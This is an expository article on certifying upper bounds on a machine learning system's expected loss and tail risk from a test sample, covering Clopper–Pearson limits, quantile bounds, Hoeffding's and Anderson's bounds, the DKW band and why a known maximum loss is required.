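# Certifying the Expected Loss of a Machine Learning System from a Test Sample

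## What a certified bound on a model's loss says

A certified bound on a machine learning system's loss is an upper limit on how badly the system does, on average or in its worst cases. A tester computes it from a limited number of trials, and it holds at a confidence level that the tester picks beforehand. Testers need such bounds because they can try a system on only a few hundred or a few thousand cases, while its users may bring millions. Statisticians derived the first bounds of this kind in the 1930s, and mathematicians were still improving them in 2026.

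### Losses, averages and tails

A loss is a number that scores how bad one output was, with 0 for a harmless one. Whoever chooses the scale has to judge which mistakes matter. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) give the example of software that sorts MRI scans into diagnoses. They assign a loss of 100 to missing a stroke and 0.1 to missing a normal scan, though both mistakes would count equally in an accuracy figure.

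Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers customers' questions. The company scores an answer 0 if it is harmless, 0.5 if it misleads the customer in a way a later message can repair, and 1 if it does the worst damage an answer could do. The company draws 100 questions at random from those customers send and scores the assistant's answers.

| Loss | Cases | Contribution to the mean | Place in the sorted sample |
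|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 0 | 0 to 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 to 1 |

The sample mean is 0.03. The five worst cases, which are 5% of the sample, average (4 × 0.5 + 1)/5 = 0.6.

Both numbers describe 100 answers the company has already seen, but the company wants to know about the rest. The losses on those depend on the loss distribution, which is how often each size of loss occurs across all the conditions of use. Nobody knows this distribution. Its average is the expected loss, also called the risk.

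An average doesn't show how losses are spread across cases, so testers also look at quantiles. Write $F(x)$ for the share of cases whose loss is at most $x$. The quantile at $p$, written $F^{-1}(p)$ and called value at risk (VaR) in finance, is the smallest $x$ for which $F(x) \ge p$. A quantile doesn't measure the losses above it, so the company's sample looks perfect at the 95% quantile, which is 0. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) includes those losses by averaging over a given share of the worst cases. At the 95% level, it averages the worst 5% of cases, which gives 0.6 for the company's sample.

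If one plots $F^{-1}(p)$ against $p$, from the mildest cases on the left to the worst on the right, the expected loss is the area under the curve:

$$E[L] = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(p)\,dp.$$

For the sample, the area under the curve is the sum of two strips, one of width 0.04 and height 0.5 and the other of width 0.01 and height 1, which gives 0.03. For the general case, suppose $p$ is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The height $F^{-1}(p)$ is at most $x$ exactly when $p$ is at most $F(x)$, which has probability $F(x)$. A randomly chosen height therefore has the same distribution as a loss, so the curve's average height, which equals the area under it, is the average loss. Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, treat this identity as well known and use it to derive a bound.

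The identity links bounds on quantiles to bounds on averages. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, write a family of risks as weighted areas under the quantile curve, $\int_0^1 \psi(p) F^{-1}(p)\,dp$. Equal weight everywhere gives the expected loss. Weight $1/(1-\beta)$ beyond $\beta$, and none before it, gives the CVaR at level $\beta$. All the weight at $\beta$ gives the VaR. A curve that is never below the true quantile curve therefore gives upper bounds on all of these risks at once.

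If losses are never negative, the expected loss also limits the CVaR. The area under the quantile function beyond $\beta$ cannot exceed the whole area, so the CVaR is at most $E[L]/(1-\beta)$. This limit is often weak, since an expected loss of 0.05 still allows the worst 5% of cases to average 1.

### The guarantee

A certificate requires, among other things, a known bound $B$ that no single loss can exceed and that the tester fixes before testing. Without it, a rare, enormous loss that the sample happened to miss could make the expected loss arbitrarily large. For the assistant, $B = 1$ because the loss scale has a maximum of 1.

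The sample has to be i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed. Each case comes from the same distribution without regard to the others, and that distribution has to be the one the system will meet in deployment. (A company that tests on questions its own engineers wrote has a sample from the engineers' distribution, and real test sets often fail the condition in less obvious ways.)

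The cases must also be new to the system. Bates and colleagues split the data in two, train on one part, and compute the bound from the other, the calibration sample. They put no conditions on how the system is trained. The training data may even come from a different distribution, as long as the calibration and future cases share the same distribution.

Given losses $L_1, \dots, L_n$ from such a sample, a certificate is a number $\hat R^+(L_1, \dots, L_n)$ with the property that

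$$P\big(R \le \hat R^+(L_1, \dots, L_n)\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

for every loss distribution between 0 and $B$. Here $R$ is the true risk, whether expected loss or CVaR, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, the true risk is at most the computed number. For the assistant take $\delta = 0.05$.

The guarantee is distribution-free because it holds "for every loss distribution". Not all statistical certification has this property. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose to certify neural networks for regulators with a tool named RoMA. It perturbs an input at random many times, records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time, and fits a normal curve to those scores, transforming them first if they look skewed. RoMA then calculates the probability of a failure from the fitted curve. Levy and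 Perl acknowledge that the scores do not follow a normal curve in every domain. A curve that fits most of the scores may also fit badly in the tail, where the failures are. A distribution-free bound does not require the scores to follow a particular curve, but it is usually larger.

The probability in the formula comes from the random sample, which determines the computed bound. The true risk $R$ is a fixed, unknown number. Once the company has computed a bound from its 100 losses, the statement "the risk is at most this" is either true or false, and the 95% describes the method that produced it. A laboratory that certified a thousand unrelated systems at this level, each from a fresh sample, should expect no more than about 50 of the certificates to be false, but it would not know which ones.

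An absurd method shows how much this matters. It ignores the data, rolls a twenty-sided die, and reports 0 if the die lands on 1 and $B$ otherwise. The reported number is a correct upper bound at least 95% of the time, whatever the loss distribution, so the method satisfies the definition. But if the die landed on 1 for the assistant, the company would hold a 95% certificate of zero expected loss for a system that has already given five harmful answers, and no reasonable person would be 95% sure that its expected loss is zero. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this mistake the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy, which confuses what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found that such misreadings are prevalent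 in every population studied, including experienced, well-educated people.

Snell and Griffiths make a similar complaint about methods that do use the data. They argue that a user cares about the observed losses, whereas these methods control an average over many datasets that nobody observed. Their Bayesian alternative gives a probability for the risk itself, given the observed losses. This normally requires a prior, which weights the possible loss distributions before any data arrive, and they avoid choosing one by taking the worst case over priors. The guarantee in the formula above needs no prior, but it only describes how the method performs across datasets.

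The certificate depends only on $B$, $\delta$ and the list of losses, so the same values give the same certificate whether the answers came from a large neural network, a lookup table or a person. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because developers of commercial models disclose less and less about how they train them.

### On average, but not for each output

The guarantee covers only the average, not single outputs. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, illustrate this with a doctor who tells each patient the range in which their blood pressure will fall after treatment. The ranges may be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, provided they are right for enough older patients.

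Without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual patient. If patients' characteristics vary continuously, the sample contains nobody exactly like the next patient, and a method that must work for every distribution has to allow for a sudden jump in outcomes at that point. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that any method with a guarantee for each individual must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost all such points.

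The paper then considers a weaker requirement, 95% accuracy within every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. The crude way to meet it is to require an overall error rate of 5% × 10% = 0.5%, which makes the ranges very wide. The paper's main theorem is that no method can do essentially better.

The same arithmetic applies to losses. Among subgroups that make up 5% of cases, the worst 5% have the highest average loss, and that average is the CVaR at the 95% level. A certified bound on this CVaR is therefore also a bound on the average loss of every subgroup of at least that size, including those nobody thought to check. If the company's five bad answers all went to customers who wrote in Portuguese, the mean of 0.03 would not reveal this, but the CVaR of 0.6 would show how high the average loss could be for a group of five.

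Recent tools that appear to offer more also provide guarantees only on average. *LOCUS* (2026) gives an upper bound on a deployed predictor's loss for each input, so that an operator can flag risky inputs, but the finite-sample guarantee for these bounds holds on average over inputs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) warns that its reliability level describes average accuracy over queries, and that practitioners in medicine, law or finance should never treat it as the sole evidence of safety.

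### Test scores and proofs

Most published results for AI models are not certificates in this sense. Chandrahas (2026) writes in *evalci* that the dominant practice in evaluating language models is to report one accuracy number per model and declare the higher one better, without checking whether chance could explain the gap. Chandrahas reanalysed a public ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

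A raw score is not a reliable upper bound on expected loss because a test sample can miss rare failures. For example, if a system has the maximum loss of 1 in 1% of cases and a loss of 0 in the rest, its expected loss is 0.01. The chance that 100 independent test cases contain no failure is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A tester who drew such a sample would report a loss of 0, which is below the true value.

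NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A certificate is a claim about performance across a wider population, which must be the one the system will face in use.

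At the other extreme, formal verification aims to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in some region. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the basic technique. From the range of allowed inputs, the verifier computes, layer by layer, a range that is sure to contain the network's outputs. If that range lies within the safe zone, the property holds for every allowed input, with no δ. Otherwise, the verifier must split the region and try again, or return "unknown".

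This requires the network's weights, and for a common class of networks the problem is NP-complete. It requires a property that can be written as a formula, which rules out one like "misleads the customer". The regions also tend to be small. A task in the field's annual competition might be to determine whether a classifier's answer can change when the pixels of a single image change by no more than a set limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

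Neither kind of assurance implies the other, since a proof about the neighbourhood of one image doesn't establish how often deployment will bring images from outside it, and a certificate on the average loss doesn't establish how the model will handle that image. Levy and Perl report a comparison of sampling with exact calculation, which is possible on very small networks. On networks of about 300 neurons for avoiding aircraft collisions, RoMA's estimates of the failure probability came within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That agreement is good for many purposes, but it is far from the standard they cite for flight control, a failure probability of at most $10^{-9}$ per hour.

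Deciding how low a bound must be is separate from calculating how low it can be, and Levy and Perl argue that no major regulatory framework for AI has set a numerical requirement. The company has 95 losses of 0, four of 0.5 and one of 1, with $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. It wants the smallest bounds it can certify on its assistant's expected loss and on the average of the worst 5% of losses. A bound of 1 is always valid for both but useless, while the sample values of 0.03 and 0.6 leave no margin for an unlucky draw. The smallest bounds it can certify lie in between and, with only five losses above zero in the sample, depend a good deal on the method.

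## Exact bounds from a test sample, 1934 to 1969

The textbook way to put a margin on an average is to treat the sample mean as normally distributed, estimate its standard deviation from the sample, and add a multiple of that to the mean. This works for large samples whose losses are well spread out, but not for a system that rarely goes wrong. If 100 test cases all have a loss of 0, the estimated standard deviation is 0 and so is the margin, even though the system may fail in one case out of fifty.

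In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024), Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues tested the normal method on a simulated system with a rare, large outcome. With 500 runs, an interval meant to contain the true mean 95% of the time contained it about 39% of the time. This happened because the outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in each run, so 500 runs miss it 61% of the time.

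Statisticians call a bound exact if its confidence level holds at every sample size, not just in the limit. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) uses the word in this sense. The classical exact bounds begin with a count.

### Counting failures

Suppose the company with the customer assistant records only whether each answer failed, and counts any loss above 0 as a failure. It has 5 failures in 100 cases and wants an upper bound on the failure rate $p$. The number of failures $K$ in $n$ i.i.d. cases has a binomial distribution:

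$$P(K \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, used this formula to derive confidence limits for $p$, and printed charts for looking up the limits or planning the sample size. The chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures falls as the failure rate rises, and the upper limit after $k$ failures is the rate at which this chance equals $\delta$.

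The limit is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $p$ be the true rate and $k^*$ the largest count for which $P(K \le k^*) < \delta$. The limit lies below $p$ only if the tester sees $k^*$ or fewer failures, which has probability below $\delta$. If no such count exists, the limit never lies below $p$. This argument doesn't require a normal approximation or a large sample.

In practice, a computer calculates the limit as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. Five failures in 100 give a 95% upper limit of 10.2%. If the company counts only answers with the worst loss, it has one failure in 100 and a limit of 4.7%.

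With no failures the formula shrinks to one term, and the limit solves $(1-p)^n = \delta$:

$$\hat p = 1 - \delta^{1/n}.$$

Since $1 - e^{-x}$ is never more than $x$, this is at most $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. At 95% confidence $\ln 20$ is 2.996, which gives the rule of three, that after $n$ cases without a failure, the failure rate is at most $3/n$. The rule gives 3% for $n = 100$, compared with 2.95% from the exact formula, and 30% for $n = 10$, compared with 25.9%. It is rough for tiny samples, but it never gives a bound below the exact one. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

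No valid method can do better than the exact formula on a clean sample. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, show why with a small example. A system with a loss of 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the rest produces four clean cases in a row with probability $0.5^4$, or 6.25%. A 95% method may be wrong at most 5% of the time, so it must return at least 0.5 after four clean cases. The exact formula gives 0.527. The same reasoning works for any $n$. If a method returned less than $1-\delta^{1/n}$ after a clean sample, a system with a failure rate between those two values would produce clean samples, and so false certificates, with probability greater than $\delta$.

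With a small number of failures the limit still has some slack, because $K$ can only be a whole number. The smallest limit that 100 cases can produce is 2.95%, so for any system with a lower failure rate the certificate is always true, and the actual confidence is 100% rather than the stated 95%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the choice between exact and approximate methods as a trade-off. It names Clopper and Pearson's interval as by far the most widely used exact one, and reports that some regulators insist on exact intervals.

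### Bounding a quantile with an observed loss

A count of failures doesn't record how large the losses are. To use their sizes, the tester can sort the losses from smallest to largest, $L_{(1)} \le \dots \le L_{(n)}$. One of these order statistics can serve as an upper bound on a quantile.

Suppose the tester proposes $L_{(k)}$ as a bound on the quantile $F^{-1}(p)$. The proposal is too low only if at least $k$ of the $n$ losses fall below the true quantile. A single loss falls below it with probability at most $p$, because $F^{-1}(p)$ is the smallest value at which $F$ reaches $p$. So

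$$P\big(L_{(k)} < F^{-1}(p)\big) \le P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,p) \ge k\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n,p)$ is the number of successes in $n$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $p$. The tester takes the smallest $k$ for which the right-hand side is at most $\delta$.

For the largest observed loss, $k = n$ and the right-hand side is $p^n$. To bound the 99th percentile at 95% confidence, the tester needs $0.99^n \le 0.05$, or

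$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.07.$$

So 299 cases are necessary, since the chance of error is 5.004% with 298 and 4.95% with 299. Clopper and Pearson's limit also falls to 1% at 299 clean cases, because both calculations solve $p^n = \delta$. A tester who would rather not rely on the largest loss can use the second largest, but then needs 473 cases.

The company has only 100, so not even its largest loss will do, and the only certificate available for that percentile is $B$ itself. The 95th percentile is within reach:

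| Proposed bound on the 95th percentile | Its value in the sample | Greatest chance that it is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss, $L_{(100)}$ | 1 | 0.6% |
| Second largest, $L_{(99)}$ | 0.5 | 3.7% |
| Third largest, $L_{(98)}$ | 0.5 | 11.8% |

The second largest loss passes but the third largest doesn't, so the company can certify that the 95th percentile is at most 0.5. The 95th percentile in the sample was 0.

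A quantile bound of this kind does not involve $B$, so it is valid even for losses that have no maximum. This makes quantiles easier to certify than averages. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference in a simulated process whose total has no known upper limit. 100 runs were enough to place the 30% quantile between 9 and 11, but the same runs gave only a lower limit for the mean, 10.08.

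Quantiles have their own weakness, because a tiny change in the distribution can make them jump. Suppose exactly 95% of the assistant's answers were harmless, so that the true 95th percentile was 0. A valid method has to allow for the possibility that the share is 94.99%, in which case the percentile is at least 0.5 on the company's scale. However many cases the company tested, its bound would be 0.5 or above in at least 95% of samples. Budde and colleagues make the same point with a quantity that is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Its median is 1, but they note that any sound upper bound will be 2.

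### From a quantile to the average

A quantile bound leads to a bound on the expected loss once $B$ is known. Suppose that at most a share $1-p$ of cases has a loss above some number $q$. Call the actual share $s$. Those cases have losses of at most $B$ and the others have losses of at most $q$, so

$$E[L] \le (1-s)\,q + s\,B = q + s\,(B-q).$$

The right-hand side grows with $s$, and $s$ is at most $1-p$. Putting in that value gives

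$$E[L] \le p\,q + (1-p)\,B.$$

This replaces the quantile curve with a one-step staircase, which has height $q$ up to $p$ and height $B$ from there on. The area under the staircase is at least the area under the curve.

The company has certified $q = 0.5$ at $p = 0.95$, which bounds the expected loss by $0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.525$. This bound is poor because it counts each harmless answer as a loss of 0.5. The company gets a better bound with $q = 0$. By Clopper and Pearson's limit, at most 10.2% of answers have any loss, and no loss exceeds 1, so the expected loss is at most 0.102. The sample mean is 0.03. Part of the gap comes from treating answers with a loss of 0.5 as if they had a loss of 1.

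The company can recover some of that by using two cut-offs. Every loss between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$L \le 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[L > 0] + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[L > 0.5],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Taking averages on both sides gives

$$E[L] \le 0.5\,P(L>0) + 0.5\,P(L>0.5).$$

The company now needs two Clopper–Pearson limits to hold at the same time, so it computes each at 97.5% confidence. The chance that at least one fails is then at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. The limits are 0.1128 for five cases in 100 and 0.0545 for one in 100, and half their sum is 0.084.

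The resulting bound is lower than 0.102 because repairable answers now count for half, even though each of the two limits is looser than it would be alone. The company must choose its cut-offs before it sees the losses. If it tried several at 95% each and published the lowest result, the chance of a false certificate could exceed 5%.

More cut-offs would follow a finer loss scale more closely, but each would use up part of $\delta$. The two ways to avoid this are to use the sample mean instead of cut-offs and to find a margin that covers every cut-off at once.

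### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding took the first way in 1963. His inequality limits how far the sample mean $\bar L$ of $n$ independent losses between 0 and $B$ is likely to fall below the expected loss:

$$P\big(E[L] - \bar L \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{B^2}\right).$$

Masashi Okamoto had proved the special case for failure counts in 1959.

The proof starts by turning the shortfall into a product. For any $s > 0$, the event on the left is the same as

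$$\exp\!\Big(s \sum_{i=1}^n (E[L] - L_i)\Big) \ge e^{sn\varepsilon}.$$

By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a level $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$. Because the cases are independent, the mean of the exponential on the left is a product of $n$ equal factors, one for each case. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most $e^{s^2B^2/8}$ for any loss between 0 and $B$. The probability is therefore at most

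$$\exp\!\left(\frac{n s^2 B^2}{8} - s n \varepsilon\right).$$

This holds for every $s$, so one may pick the $s$ that makes it smallest, which is $4\varepsilon/B^2$. Substituting it gives the inequality.

To turn the inequality into a certificate, one sets its right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solves for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E[L] \le \bar L + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

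For the company, the margin is $\sqrt{2.996/200} = 0.122$, so the bound is $0.03 + 0.122 = 0.152$. This is worse than the bound of 0.102 from counting failures.

The margin depends only on $B$, $\delta$ and $n$, not on the observed losses. A system with no losses in 100 cases gets the same margin of 0.122, whereas Clopper and Pearson's limit is 0.030. The factor $e^{s^2B^2/8}$ has to cover the most variable losses that $B$ permits, which are 0 half the time and $B$ the other half, with a standard deviation of $B/2$. Hoeffding's formula does not use the fact that a small expected loss limits the standard deviation further. If the expected loss is 0.03 and $B$ is 1, for example, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.17.

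The relative difference grows with the sample size, because Hoeffding's margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ while the rule of three's bound shrinks as $1/n$. If every case is clean, a tester needs 299 cases to certify an expected loss of at most 0.01 by Clopper and Pearson's method and 14,979 by Hoeffding's.

Even where failures are common, Hoeffding's bound requires a larger sample than necessary when each result is either pass or fail. Budde and colleagues (2024) calculated how many runs are needed to estimate a failure probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The Okamoto–Hoeffding formula requires 18,445, while Clopper and Pearson's method requires at most 9,701, the number needed when half of the runs fail. They also surveyed software for statistical model checking, which estimates the behaviour of a modelled system by random simulation. Of eight tools that estimate a probability from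 a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method by default, and three of those five used the Okamoto–Hoeffding formula.

Hoeffding's inequality is useful when small losses are common. Suppose another assistant had 40 answers with a loss of 0.1 and 60 with none. Its sample mean is 0.04, so Hoeffding's bound is 0.162. Counting any loss as a failure bounds the share of failures, and therefore the expected loss, at about 0.49. Hoeffding's inequality also holds when the cases are independent but come from different distributions, in which case it bounds the average of their expected losses.

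According to Bentkus (2004), *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, nobody improved on Hoeffding's results until 1995. Hoeffding's bound uses the sample only through its mean. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (Phan and Learned-Miller, 2026) defines the best possible bound of that kind, which is never worse than Hoeffding's but takes a long time to compute.

### A band around the whole distribution

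The second way out predates Hoeffding's paper. Let $\hat F(x)$ be the share of the sample with a loss of at most $x$. For each single $x$ the tester could bound the true share $F(x)$ with a binomial calculation. In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that one margin is enough for all $x$ together. In the one-sided form that certificates need, and with the constant now known to be correct, their result is

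$$P\big(F(x) \ge \hat F(x) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } x\big) \ge 1 - e^{-2n\varepsilon^2},$$

for any $\varepsilon$ large enough to make $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ at most a half.

The same margin can be used for every loss distribution. If $F$ is continuous, replacing each loss $L_i$ with $F(L_i)$ gives numbers that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This replacement does not change the largest gap between $\hat F$ and $F$, so the gap has the same distribution for every continuous $F$. When many losses share the same value, the gap tends to be smaller, so the margin is still safe.

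The 1956 proof did not specify the constant in front of the exponential. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved that it can be 1 for the one-sided band, as Birnbaum and McCarty had conjectured in 1958, and 2 for the two-sided band. He also proved that neither constant can be smaller. Dudley (2011), in *The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequality with Sharp Constant*, explains why 2 is the best possible. As the sample grows, the gap multiplied by $\sqrt n$ behaves like a random curve called the Brownian bridge, whose extremes rule out a smaller constant.

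*A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) removes Massart's condition that the one-sided failure probability be at most a half, and Le Boudec (2026) gives another proof in *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart Inequality*. Neither changes the margin at the confidence levels that testers use.

Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2} = \delta$ gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which for the company is again 0.122. The band looks like this:

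| Loss $x$ | Share of the sample at or below $x$ | Certified share at or below $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.828 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.868 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, because $B = 1$ |

All the rows hold simultaneously at 95% confidence. Budde and colleagues (2025) emphasise that the tester therefore does not need to divide $\delta$ among the risks that the band bounds.

The band is convenient but much less precise. For the first row alone, Clopper and Pearson's method certifies that at least 89.8% of answers are harmless, while the band certifies only 82.8%. Above the 86.8th percentile the band gives no bound below $B$, so it cannot reproduce the company's certificate of 0.5 for the 95th percentile. The band uses the same margin of 0.122 everywhere, even though sampling error varies with the share being estimated. In 100 cases, the standard error is 0.05 for a share near one half but only 0.022 for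 a share near 0.95. Snell and colleagues point to the same weakness in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is closely related to the band and has little power to detect differences in the tails.

### Anderson's bound on the mean

In 1969 the statistician T. W. Anderson used such a band to bound the mean. Among all the distributions that fit inside the band, the one with the largest mean is its lower edge, with whatever share is left over placed at $B$. If the true distribution lies inside the band, its mean cannot be larger. Learned-Miller and Thomas write the result in terms of the sorted losses, which for a general $B$ becomes

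$$E[L] \le B - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\!\Big(0, \frac{i}{n} - \varepsilon\Big)\big(L_{(i+1)} - L_{(i)}\big), \qquad L_{(n+1)} = B.$$

Only two gaps between neighbouring losses in the company's sample are larger than zero. One runs from 0 to 0.5, after the 95th loss, and the other from 0.5 to 1, after the 99th. The bound is

$$1 - 0.828 \times 0.5 - 0.868 \times 0.5 = 0.152.$$

(Anderson himself could not have computed this figure. As *Rapid Approximate Aggregation with Distribution-Sensitive Interval Guarantees* (2020) points out, the constant in the 1956 inequality was still unknown when he wrote.)

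Hoeffding's bound is also 0.152, exactly equal to Anderson's. One can also compute Anderson's bound by replacing the mildest 12.2% of the sample with losses of $B$ and taking the mean. Hoeffding's bound adds 12.2% of $B$ to the sample mean without removing anything. Anderson's bound is therefore lower by the amount that the mildest 12.2% contributed to the sample mean. In the company's sample, those cases all have a loss of 0, so the two bounds are equal. They will also be equal for any system whose outputs are mostly harmless, which is the kind that people most want to certify.

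Learned-Miller and Thomas prove that Anderson's bound is never higher than Hoeffding's. They also claim that it is strictly lower whenever $\delta$ is at most a half, but the company's sample is a counterexample. To show that the difference is strict, they multiply an improvement by the gap between the two smallest losses, which is zero in this sample.

Anderson's bound is tighter than Hoeffding's when even good outputs carry some loss. If the 95 harmless answers each had a loss of 0.1, the sample mean would be 0.125, Hoeffding's bound 0.247, and Anderson's 0.235. The gap is larger when the scale extends well below the losses the system actually receives. Suppose the harmless answers again had a loss of 0, and the company allowed scores down to −1 for exceptionally helpful answers, but none of the 100 answers received a negative score. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the whole range,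 so it would double, and the bound would rise from 0.152 to 0.275. Anderson's bound needs no lower limit on the losses and would stay at 0.152.

On the original scale, the 95% confidence bounds on expected loss are as follows. The second column of figures is for a system with 100 clean cases.

| Method | The company's assistant | 100 cases without loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.152 | 0.122 |
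| Anderson | 0.152 | 0.122 |
| Clopper–Pearson on cases with any loss, times $B$ | 0.102 | 0.030 |
| Clopper–Pearson at cut-offs 0 and 0.5 | 0.084 | 0.036 |

The method in the last row is the better choice for the assistant but the worse one for the clean system, because splitting $\delta$ loosens the bound and the clean system has no repairable answers to discount. Both counting methods do better than the band here because the band has to hold at every possible cut-off, while a scale with the values 0, 0.5 and 1 has only two that matter.

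Half a century after Anderson published his bound, Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021), in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, judged it to be arguably the best proven one for small samples. Others had proposed bands with different shapes, but none was better than his on every sample. Abraham's calculations suggest how much room for improvement remained. He used the same three-value scale as the company's, with 30 cases and a nominal confidence of 95%, and computed two-sided intervals for the mean across a grid of 3,321 loss distributions. Anderson's intervals had an average width of 0.426 and Hoeffding's 0.470. For every distribution on the grid, both contained the true mean at least 99.1% of the time, so they missed it less than a fifth as often as the nominal confidence allowed.

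## Why the largest possible loss must be known

All the upper bounds on expected loss so far depend on $B$, which the company knew because it had designed the loss scale. Suppose it now scores the same 100 answers by what they cost in dollars. Ninety-five cost nothing, four cost $50 each and one cost $100, so the sample mean is $3. The cost of the most expensive possible answer is much less clear.

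### A loss that the sample misses

Suppose that one answer in 10,000 also costs $1,000,000. This adds 1,000,000/10,000 = $100 to the expected loss. The chance that 100 test cases contain no such answer is $0.9999^{100}$, or about 99%, so the company's sample would nearly always look the same with or without the rare failure. A loss of $10 billion with probability one in a million would add even more, $10,000, and 100 test cases would miss it 99.99% of the time.

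No method can certify the expected loss without knowing the largest possible loss. Let $U$ be an upper bound on the expected loss, computed from $n$ losses, and suppose it is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every loss distribution with a finite mean. Take any system, with loss distribution $F$, and any number $m$ above its expected loss. Suppose a second system behaves like the first, except that with small probability $\varepsilon$ it causes a very large loss, chosen so that its expected loss is $m$.

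For the second system, $U$ must be at least $m$ with probability $1-\delta$ or more. But with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ a sample from the second system contains no enormous loss, and then it is simply a sample from the first. It follows that

$$P_F(U \ge m) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n - \delta.$$

This holds for every $\varepsilon$ above zero, so $P_F(U \ge m)$ is at least $1-\delta$. This bound holds for every $m$, so $U$ must be infinite with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every system, even one that never causes any loss.

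This is the core of a theorem by Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, restate it for confidence intervals: if a method is certain to give a bounded interval for even one distribution, its guaranteed confidence over all distributions is zero. They add that this holds even if the mean, the variance and all higher moments are assumed to be finite. The theorem also covers testers who decide after each case whether to continue, so testing until the results look convincing doesn't help.

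If the twenty-sided die method from the first section returns infinity instead of $B$, it is still a valid 95% method, and it returns a finite number 5% of the time. No valid 95% method can return a finite number more often, even if it uses the data.

The tester can't get $B$ from the sample either, so it has to come from outside the test. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) discusses a corollary on quantities for which no upper limit computed from data has any guaranteed confidence. These include the top of the loss range and the variance.

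The method also has to use the largest possible loss. Romano and Wolf give the example of the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly resampling the observed losses. When every observed loss is 0, the bootstrap's margin is 0, like that of the normal approximation, so its guaranteed confidence is zero even when all losses lie between 0 and 1.

### A lower bound needs no maximum

If losses are never negative, a tester can certify a lower bound on the expected loss without knowing the largest possible loss $B$. An enormous loss that the sample missed can only raise the mean, so it cannot make the lower bound false.

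To check whether the expected loss could be as low as $m$, the tester picks a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\prod_{i=1}^n \left(1 - t + t\,\frac{L_i}{m}\right).$$

If the expected loss is at most $m$, each factor has a mean of at most 1. The cases are independent, so the product also has a mean of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the product reaches $1/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta$. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out an expected loss of at most $m$ if the product is 20 or more.

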